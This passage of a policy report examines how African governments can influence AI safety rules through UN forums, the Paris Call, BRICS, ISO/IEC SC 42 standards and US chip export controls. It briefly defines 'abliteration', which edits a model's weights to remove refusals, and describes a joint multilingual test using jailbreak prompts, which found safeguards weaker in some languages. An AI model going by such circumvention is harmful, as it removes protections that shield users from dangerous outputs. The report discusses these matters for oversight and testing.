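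Safety rules could therefore weaken this fallback. In the Paris Call of November 2026, frontier developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and in the same sentence mention preserving the benefits of open-weight development. If a later, binding text left out those benefits, it could stop companies from publishing their most useful models. African delegates should check AI safety drafts for such restrictions, as their predecessors in 2001 checked drug pricing proposals for limits on parallel imports.

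### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly established two AI bodies by consensus. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. Tombe and Kilungu count eight Africans among them, or 20% of the seats, which is less than Africa's share of UN members but close to its share of the world's population. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and has begun to issue briefs on particular subjects. Its members are experts, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the panel "explicitly non-political". The African members therefore cannot bargain for their governments, but they can help decide which risks receive attention, and governments can later cite the panel's findings.

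The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political body, but it cannot make binding decisions. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, ended their work in September with an 18-page summary.

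Governments were far apart in their Geneva statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. According to the post, universal access to AI was the recurring theme on which governments might actually make commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the co-chairs' summary featured child protection prominently, and that the Dialogue's main difficulty is getting so many governments to agree on more than the minimum they all accept.

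The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is more promising for a delegation with a text to propose. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both bodies. None of the Dialogue's four co-chairs so far has been African, although Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Compact.

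In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked countries to develop one within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. But African governments can cite the deadline when others try to delay discussion.

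The UN Security Council, which can make binding decisions, held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September. African states have three of its 15 seats, all temporary, and the United States can veto any resolution. The meeting was still useful for finding common ground. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both asked for better ways to report AI incidents.

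### Summits and the Paris Call

Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits since 2023. The host invites the participants and leads the drafting of a voluntary declaration, which each government then decides whether to sign. At the first summit, 28 countries signed, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. No African country has hosted a summit, though hosting would give it more control over the agenda than signing does.

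Smaller groups of governments have moved faster. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories included at least one African country but not the United States or China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

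The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of evaluation tools and results, and earlier warnings of serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, and to outside evaluation "where appropriate".

The first published list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), named six governments, none of them African, along with ten companies and four civil society signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Sierra Leone, Japan and Britain, and nine companies. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities,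 which the Canadian version does not. Small changes may therefore have been possible until very late, at least for governments involved in the drafting.

The French group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, since the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have, so a government that joins can ask three major companies to keep the promises in it.

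| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it produces | African seats or signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Members agree on their findings | Reports and briefs | 8 of 40 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus companies and civil society | Governments seek agreement in consultations | Summaries, then "common understandings" in 2027 | Open to all 54 African members; none of four co-chairs |
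| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations | 3 of 28 countries in 2023 |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that sign | Each signatory chooses whether to join | Voluntary commitments | 1 of 9 governments |
| BRICS | Large emerging economies, including China | Consensus | Declarations and joint projects | South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia |

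### What African governments have asked for

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is mainly about development. Okolo and Raji list its five areas as the benefits of AI, African skills and infrastructure, reducing risks, work with industry, and international cooperation. The risks include bias, unemployment and unequal access to AI. The Africa Declaration of April 2025 also sought investment. Neither document gives negotiators a detailed position on systems that escape human control.

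South Africa has gone further on frontier safety. In New Delhi on 13 September 2026, President Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (*Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*). He listed the dangers that developers themselves describe, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that humans may struggle to control. According to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), the proposal also includes principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as models become more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

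The proposal addresses part of Abungu and colleagues' warning because it pairs development with stricter safety rules. It does not specify who would choose the evaluators or what would happen if a company refused access. A BRICS body would also have little power over American companies, although it could have some over Chinese ones if Beijing agreed.

South Africa is using the UN as well. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) reports that its ambassador there, Mxolisi Nkosi, wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing countries to develop a global framework. The two proposals could support each other if BRICS tested an evaluation method that the UN later adopted. They could also compete for the time of the same few officials.

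Morocco has concentrated on the UN. Its ambassador, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework before the Geneva session, according to *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026). In 2024 Morocco and the United States set up an informal group of UN members on AI for sustainable development, and Zambia and China set up another on building AI capacity. Sierra Leone chose the Paris Call. Its president, Julius Maada Bio, has asked for closer cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice, according to the headline of *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation* (Office of the President of Sierra Leone).

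These governments all want more African participation, but they have chosen different partners and emphasize different issues. *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026) describes the South African president as a supporter of China's plan. Morocco has worked with Washington, and Sierra Leone has joined a French initiative. South Africa wants independent checks on powerful models, while the African Union's strategy gives more attention to skills, infrastructure and local harms.

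Africa could benefit from having partners in several camps. In 1990 no African government belonged to the group that drafted TRIPS. Today South Africa can report from BRICS, Sierra Leone from the Paris Call and Kenya from the network of AI safety institutes. But these governments would have to share drafts with one another, and each may hesitate to pass on what a powerful partner has told it in confidence. Nelson also found that African coalitions struggle when many institutions deal with the same subject, which is another reason to expect difficulty.

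### Doubts about the African Union as a rule-maker

Spiniello asks how the African Union can influence rules when many parties can formally take part but a few powers control the infrastructure and the agenda. European rules spread because companies want to sell in Europe, and American and Chinese practices spread with platforms, equipment and loans. The African Union has no comparable way to make companies follow its strategy.

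The African Union has also been slow to make binding law. It adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but the treaty took effect only in 2023, after 15 states had ratified it. At the same pace, a binding African treaty on AI would take effect in the mid-2030s. The convention shows that the organisation can produce binding law, so the main problem is slow ratification by member states.

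Some African governments may also resist rules that limit their own use of AI. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that used AI-generated images to promote pro-government messages during Kenya's 2024 protests. In Ethiopia, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab. If only governments write a continental position, they may therefore demand accountability from foreign companies but say little about how states use AI.

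Research ICT Africa wants African delegations to insist on the continental strategy as the reference point at the UN, because otherwise each will negotiate alone with larger powers. The advice to coordinate is good, but the strategy is too general to guide negotiators. A two-page mandate would be more useful. It could state which demand the African Group will not give up, which it would trade, and who may accept a change when delegates cannot reach their capitals overnight. The African Union, a full member of the G20 since 2023, could also present the mandate directly to the largest economies.

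### Choosing a forum for each demand

In 2001, the WTO needed African consent to reach a decision, and its rules bound its most powerful members. No forum negotiating AI rules offers both advantages, so an African delegation has to choose a forum according to what it wants.

The Global Dialogue is the best place to start negotiating for access to AI and help with skills. Every African government can take part, the subject already has wide support, and the African Group can use its numbers. The result would probably be a general promise, and governments would then have to secure funding for it elsewhere.

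The Paris Call is more useful for getting information about dangerous models. Joining takes little staff time, and the text promises results that governments can compare. It also says that existing evaluation networks can make results more accessible to "countries across different regions". A delegation could ask the organisers who may use the collected results, and whether incident warnings will reach every signatory or only those with frontier companies.

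The organisers want more endorsements, so a government has slightly more bargaining power before it signs than afterwards. Five African governments that offered to sign together could ask for a place in the group that designs the evaluation framework. If the organisers refused, the five would lose little. Their threat to stay out would still be weak, because the Paris Call went ahead with no African signature on its first list.

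African members can use BRICS to make demands that depend on China. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia could ask Chinese developers to keep publishing open-weight models and to share the safety tests they ran on them. Each of the three can withhold consent from a BRICS declaration, which gives them more formal power than they have in the Paris Call. But China can also withhold consent, so the group is unlikely to adopt evaluations that China opposes.

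No forum is yet suited to negotiating binding limits on frontier models. The United States rejects global control, and no existing UN process on AI can impose it. African governments that want such limits could support the September call for mandatory testing while pressing the EU and other jurisdictions that can already regulate companies by setting conditions on access to their markets.

Incident reporting may be the best demand to take to all the forums. South Africa has proposed compulsory reports, the Paris Call promises better information sharing, and Bengio and Altman support reporting systems. An African delegation could add the condition that every government whose citizens use a model is warned of incidents involving it, even if the country has no AI company or safety institute. Using the same wording in New York, Paris and BRICS meetings would save staff time and make it easier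 to notice when someone removes the condition.

A ministry with a team of three would do best to spend most of its time on the Dialogue's consultations and let other African governments cover BRICS and the Paris Call. The Dialogue's new co-chairs started in October 2026 and were still planning the process in November. A proposal from the African Group in early 2027 would reach them before they had a text to defend.

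## Seeking influence over AI safety standards

A UN text can call for tests of frontier models, but other bodies decide what to test and how. Five kinds of organisation make most of these decisions, and African institutions belong to two of them.

| Who writes the text | Who adopts it | What it covers | African participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Each company, which can also change it | The company's own thresholds and safeguards | No formal role |
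| Outside evaluators, such as METR | The evaluator, under an agreement with the company | Test methods and reports on particular models | No African evaluator appears to work inside a laboratory |
| Experts appointed by the European Commission | The Commission and EU governments approve the code, and companies choose whether to sign | Ways to comply with the EU's AI Act | No vote |
| International network of government institutes | Its ten members, by agreement | Shared practices for testing models | Kenya |
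| SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary international standards | Five voting members when it had 39 |

Companies drafted AI safety rules before regulators did, as they had drafted intellectual property rules in the industry text of 1988. A frontier developer's safety framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Developers made joint commitments on thresholds and safety assessments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report drafted mainly at Chinese institutions. The EU has already written the companies' approach into its code of practice, which calls for signatories to maintain such a framework.

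METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, now has staff working inside some laboratories, where they can see evidence that companies do not publish. African regulators have to rely on what METR and similar evaluators later release.

### Kenya's place in the network of institutes

After the first AI summit in 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024 they formed an international network in San Francisco. Kenya was a founding member, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported. The network has since dropped "safety institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government coordinates it.

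Kenya is still the network's only African member. After the network met in Seoul in 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members the network started with: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Most of the others already had a testing institute, but Kenya did not. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa. Only 26.8% of the African states it assessed had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

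This may limit what Kenya can do with its membership. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices for automated tests, and in Seoul it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Members have also published papers on open questions from a blog post that February. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than just the model, Canada about how much evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money and time are short. Kenya could have written the French paper from experience, but AISI lists no Kenyan contribution.

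### African votes in SC 42

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, was created in 2017 and first met in Beijing in April 2018. Any national standards body can join as a voting member or an observer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had 49 voting members and 26 observers by September 2025, up from 31 and 16 in December 2020.

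When the committee had 39 voting members, five of them (13%) were African: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The 2025 plan puts developing countries at a third of the whole membership but gives no separate figure for Africa.

An international standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote. If all 49 voting members took part, 13 votes against would block a standard. Five African members could not reach that number alone, but if a third of the voting members are developing countries, about 16 could do so together. African governments have no comparable power over the EU's code or a company's framework. The power to block a standard is of limited use, though, because companies can keep using their own methods if SC 42 publishes nothing.

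Drafting matters more than voting, and few Africans lead it. Only one of the 19 posts on the committee's 2025 list of officers belongs to an African, Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who co-convenes a joint working group on natural language processing (software that handles human language). Ireland, with about five million people, holds four posts, as many as the United States. It hosts the European offices of many technology companies, so it has more experts to draw on than most small countries, but its example shows that a small standards body can lead technical work.

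African officials have done better in elections to ISO's governing posts. Egypt's Khaled Hassan Sofi won the presidency for 2026–2028 by 63 votes to Argentina's 49, according to SceneNow's *Egypt Becomes First Arab Nation to Lead ISO Presidency*. Uganda has a seat on the ISO Council. But neither post involves writing AI standards. According to allAfrica's *Uganda Elected Onto International Organization for Standardization Council*, Uganda's representative said that developing countries make up as much as 75% of ISO but take very little part in its technical work.

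The shortage starts at the national level. In 2022 South Africa's standards body asked industry experts to join its information technology committees and warned that it might otherwise have to withdraw some standards, according to Engineering News' *SABS calls for industry participants in its IT standards technical committees*.

SC 42 is also slow. In April 2024 it allowed 36 months for a single amendment to its standard on AI terminology. One of its working groups lists artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, as a possible topic for five or more years from now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the researcher Fort's proposal to have the safety institutes write standards. Fort expects them to work faster, though other governments may consider the results less legitimate. For African states this would be another case of forum shifting,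 because drafting would move from a committee that any national standards body can join to a group with one African member.

### Testing the TRIPS prediction on one standard

The TRIPS talks suggest that governments that join after the rules are drafted get exceptions and delays, as least developed countries did, but not different rules. One way to test this is to look at ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and check its own work, and an auditor can certify that the organisation complies. The standard contains no rules on what a frontier model may do.

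The record of meetings kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, shows when the important choices came:

- **October 2019:** SC 42 sets up an advisory group on a management standard, at a meeting in Tokyo.
- **April 2020:** It approves a study that makes the case for the standard.
- **October 2020:** It approves the project plan.
- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish the standard.

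A country that wanted a different kind of standard had to make its case in the first year. In October 2020 SC 42 also reappointed the editors, who turn members' comments into text, for 11 other projects. Four appointments went to Britain, two each to France and Germany, and one each to China, India and Japan.

ISO keeps working documents behind a login, so outsiders cannot compare the first draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with African comments and the final text. An African member may have changed a clause without any public record of it. The list of editors shows who drafted related projects, but not whose comments they accepted.

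The published standard supports only half of the prediction. Latecomers did not get different rules, as predicted, but they also got no exceptions or delays. Because the standard is voluntary, the committee had no reason to offer poorer countries extra time. Pressure to comply comes later, for example when a foreign bank asks a software company in Accra for a certificate. The company must then pay an auditor, who should meet the requirements of another SC 42 standard, published in July 2025. Arriving late may therefore be a greater disadvantage in a standards committee than it was in the TRIPS talks, where a poor country could at least ask for a longer deadline.

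Okolo and Raji object to inviting countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted, and want those countries to help write the texts from the start. SC 42 revises its standards, which gives countries that join late another chance to help write them. In 2025, the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 planned to consider revising its existing standards within about three years.

### Joint tests that included Kiswahili

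Kenya joined the network of institutes early, and one result was a safety test in an African language. Singapore's institute led the exercise, in which nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and human annotators also reviewed them.

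The strength of the safeguards varied by language, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, so an evaluator who trusted it could report that a model was safe in Kiswahili when a Kiswahili speaker would have disagreed. The participants concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, clearer instructions for human annotators, and more checks on the AI grader.

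There is less evidence that these lessons changed how the network tests models. AISI describes guidance for outside evaluators on choosing goals and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping good records. None of these is specifically about language. Singapore's later paper recommends combining human, automated and rule-based grading. This fits the results of the multilingual test, but it would be sensible advice for tests in English too.

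The one African language among the ten is also a small sample of the continent's languages. Iluobe and Selvan cite 2026 research finding that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because Africa has so many languages. Segun and colleagues want test sets in more than 25 African languages, an African AI safety institute, and a yearly safety forum at the African Union.

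African standards bodies could try to write the lesson into a standard through the SC 42 group that Moodley helps to lead. The group is writing standards on language tasks and how to evaluate them, and expects to take up robustness and bias within about three years. A member could propose a clause like this: "The evaluator shall report results separately for each language in which the provider offers the system. Where the automated grader has not been validated in a language, a fluent speaker shall check a sample of the answers." This is specific enough for a company to estimate the cost of complying and for a regulator to check that it has.

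### The experience with food safety standards

African governments have dealt with technical committees on food trade for decades. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run jointly, sets international food standards, and specialist committees draft most of them. The standards are voluntary, but under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a national rule that conforms to them is presumed legal. Work by toxicologists and food inspectors can therefore decide which side has the easier case in a trade dispute.

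Poor attendance puts countries at a disadvantage in such a system, and it is also a problem for African states in the WTO's own food safety meetings. The WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization set up a trust fund in 2003 to help poorer countries take part in Codex. African governments could ask for similar help to take part in AI committees.

An African delegation could, however, attend SC 42, win a good clause, and still find that companies follow the EU's code because Europe is the market they care about. Peanut exporters faced a similar problem in the case Nelson discusses, where the EU's limits on toxins were stricter than the Codex standard and exporters had to meet them to sell in Europe.

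AI standards could also acquire legal force through the WTO. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If Ghana regulated AI in medical devices and departed from an SC 42 standard, a trading partner could ask it to justify the difference. The agreement covers only goods, though, and many people use AI as an online service, so the effect would be narrower than it was for food.

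### Catastrophic risk or harms already present

A delegation that secures a place in these bodies still has to decide what to ask for. Much of the argument is over whether African states should concentrate on harms AI already causes or on disasters more advanced systems might cause.

The case for addressing present harms begins with events in Africa. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips and social media bots that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned the accounts of a group that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. In Uganda, police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. African officials and researchers know more about such cases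 than the people who write company frameworks, and their own governments can provide some of the remedies.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the broader accusation that the AI safety literature has a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm, and that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out many of the people whom AI already harms. "Complete absence" is too strong if the literature includes work such as Segun and colleagues' agenda, which puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first. But the company frameworks are open to a similar criticism, since their thresholds for dangerous capabilities would not normally stop the release of a model that discriminates. At a 2024 meeting described in the World Bank's *From the margins to the center*, one participant suggested that African work on AI safety might give frontier models less priority than Western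 work does.

Supporters of work on catastrophic risk can reply that national law is enough for only some harms. A regulator in Lagos can fine a company for leaking personal data, but it cannot stop a laboratory in California from releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The resulting epidemic could reach Nigeria even if it started elsewhere. International standards are one of the few ways African governments can reduce that danger. Iluobe and Selvan add that today's standards and infrastructure will be hard to change later, so governments that wait may have fewer choices. They reject the view that safety should concern only countries that have already met their basic needs.

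The World Internet Conference partly supports both positions. It ranks crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already cause harm. It considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood, but still recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

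The two camps also overlap. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the paper urging Global South countries to help govern catastrophic risk, is one of Segun's co-authors. Iluobe and Selvan treat near-term and long-term safety as complementary, since disinformation can weaken the democratic oversight needed to control more powerful systems. Their account of the risks is convincing, but a ministry with three officials still has limited time to work on both.

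For such a ministry, testing safeguards in African languages is probably the best first demand, because it serves both aims. A model that refuses to write ethnic propaganda in English but complies in Hausa is a danger to Nigeria now. Anyone can also translate a request for help with a weapon into Hausa, so richer governments have their own reasons to accept the demand, as Canada and Japan had when they backed India's wording on compulsory licences. On other catastrophic risks, the delegation could support good drafts by governments with testing institutes instead of writing its own.

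### Entry points for a small delegation

The table estimates the yearly cost of five ways to take part in setting AI safety standards. It uses the same invented salary as before, $100,000 for 220 working days, or about $455 a day. The numbers of days are also guesses, and the costs exclude membership dues.

| Entry point | Work in a year | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send comments on a company's framework or an EU draft | 10 days | $5,000 |
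| Comment and vote on one SC 42 draft, online | 15 days | $7,000 |
| Obtain and use liaison status for an African organisation | 40 days | $18,000, shared among its members |
| Build a test set in one language and offer it to the network through Kenya | 60 days, plus $10,000 for translators | $37,000 |
| Edit an SC 42 project | 70 days, plus two trips at $4,000 each | $40,000 |

Commenting to a company or the European Commission takes little effort, but neither has to accept the comments. A vote in SC 42 is a firmer right than the chance to comment, and about half of the roughly 250 people at the committee's plenary meetings attend online. But voting members are expected to respond to every formal ballot, and the committee had 61 active projects in 2025. A small standards body would have to abstain on most ballots and study only one or two drafts.

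Liaison status lets an outside organisation contribute to SC 42's work but not vote. ISO lists 28 such organisations, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and Europe's trade union confederation, but no African one. Liaison can bring influence. For example, the OECD, which has this status, proposed a project that SC 42 added to its programme. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) is an obvious candidate because it signed a cooperation agreement with ISO in 2025, according to the Rwanda Standards Board's *ISO and ARSO sign landmark Kigali Agreement to boost technical cooperation* (2025). The African Union's strategy calls for a charter on trustworthy AI, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026). Once governments have written the charter, ARSO could base its proposals on it.

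Editing a project is the most expensive option, but it gives a country the most control over the wording. It requires an expert who can stay with the work for about three years. Several governments could share the expense, with one supplying the editor and the others sending comments and votes. They would need to start before the committee circulates its first full draft. For the terminology amendment, SC 42 planned only 12 months between that stage and publication.

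## Seeking influence over rules on computing power

African standards bodies can vote on ISO's AI standards, but no African government has a vote on who may buy advanced AI chips. The most important rules on these purchases are US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues them and can put them into force the day it publishes them.

### Why governments can regulate compute

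A developer can send a copy of a model across a border unnoticed, but training or running one on a large scale takes thousands of physical chips that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage, so the US government claims authority over chips made abroad too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments might use this control over chips to govern AI. One of the paper's 19 authors worked at Kenya's ILINA Program.

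Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips at a site by the power each chip's server draws or, if it doesn't know the number, estimates the power from visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Sites below 100 megawatts (MW) are harder to find, so this kind of monitoring works less well for small African data centres.

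Governments use four main kinds of rule:

- **Export licences.** A seller needs permission to ship chips to a particular country or customer.
- **Quotas.** A government limits the total. In January 2026, for example, the United States capped shipments of certain chips to China at 50% of the volume sold to American users, according to the text in the Federal Register.
- **Reporting thresholds.** A company must notify a government once it passes a set amount of computing. Under the EU's AI Act, this applies to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model.
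- **Conditions on cloud access.** A data centre must screen customers who rent its chips remotely, and may have to refuse some of them.

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). To calculate it, officials multiply the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800.

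### American chip rules since January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the bottom tier was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. Eight of these were African: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The top tier of 18 allies included no African country. The other 46 African members of the UN were in the middle tier, where each country could import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, between 2025 and 2027.

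BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota, then normally refuse them. Every middle-tier country had the same quota, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count either, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Companies that met American security standards could obtain their own allowances, outside the host country's quota. A government could also double its quota by signing an agreement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

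The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American partners and allies had protested. In January 2026, BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased its licensing policy for some advanced chips going to China.

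The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), affects Africa more directly. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100 chips. A data centre in Nairobi that bought its chips lawfully and later rented out that much computing power to a Chinese company would also need a licence.

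The same rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, which include Egypt and the eight embargoed African states according to BIS's list of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Exports to other African countries do not appear to need a licence on the basis of destination alone, but the Commerce Secretary can add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

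| Date | Step | Effect on African states | Chance for foreign governments to comment or bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three tiers and quotas | 46 in the middle tier, 8 in the bottom one | Talks with allies and partners beforehand, comments until 15 May, and bilateral deals for a larger quota |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the tiers | The quotas never apply | Partners and allies protest |
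| January 2026 | Easier licences for some chips to China | No direct effect | BIS issues it as a final rule |
| November 2026 | Cloud conditions and new licence requirements | Nine need licences, and the Secretary can add others | Comments until 19 January 2027, after the rule has taken effect |

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment before the November rule. Lobbying the department alone may also fail to reach the people in charge, since the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

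### Data centres and chips in Africa

Africa has about 20% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre facilities. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) quotes this estimate from Boyd Chislett, an executive at the African technology company Cassava, who gave it at a conference in Cape Town. Chislett gave no method, and Tombe and Kilungu give a higher figure of about 2%. A negotiator can learn little about AI from either figure, because a room of office servers and a building full of AI chips each count as one facility.

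Individual projects give a better idea of scale:

| Location | Companies | Size or purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, South Africa | Cassava, using Nvidia technology | 2,000 AI chips | Launched in 2026 |
| Egypt | Vodafone Egypt and Cassava | Rents Nvidia chips to public bodies and businesses | Launched by September 2026 |
| Near Casablanca, Morocco | Nexus, with Nvidia's involvement | 500 MW | Planned |
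| Olkaria, Kenya | G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Microsoft | More than $1 billion, with geothermal power | Delayed |

*Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the Egyptian site, and *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the Moroccan one. The Kenyan project was meant to support a new East African region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), the project has run into problems with power supply and government policy since its announcement in 2024. Until such sites open, many African developers will have to rent chips on other continents.

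Cassava, the company of the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is reportedly talking to investors in the United States and the Middle East about raising up to $1 billion for Nvidia chips (Popa, 2026, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the huge data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, cost $35.8 billion for computing power equal to 1,112,000 H100s, or about $32,000 for each H100. At that price, $1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 31,000 H100s. Even a data centre run by an African company would therefore rely on American chips and, to a large extent, on foreign investors.

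### The 2025 quota in megawatts

The middle-tier quota sounds large next to Cape Town's 2,000 chips and small next to an American data centre. Converting it into electricity makes the comparison easier:

1. 790 million TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 = 50,000 H100s.
2. Colossus 2 has 946 MW of power for its computing equipment. 946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 H100-equivalents = 0.85 kilowatts each.
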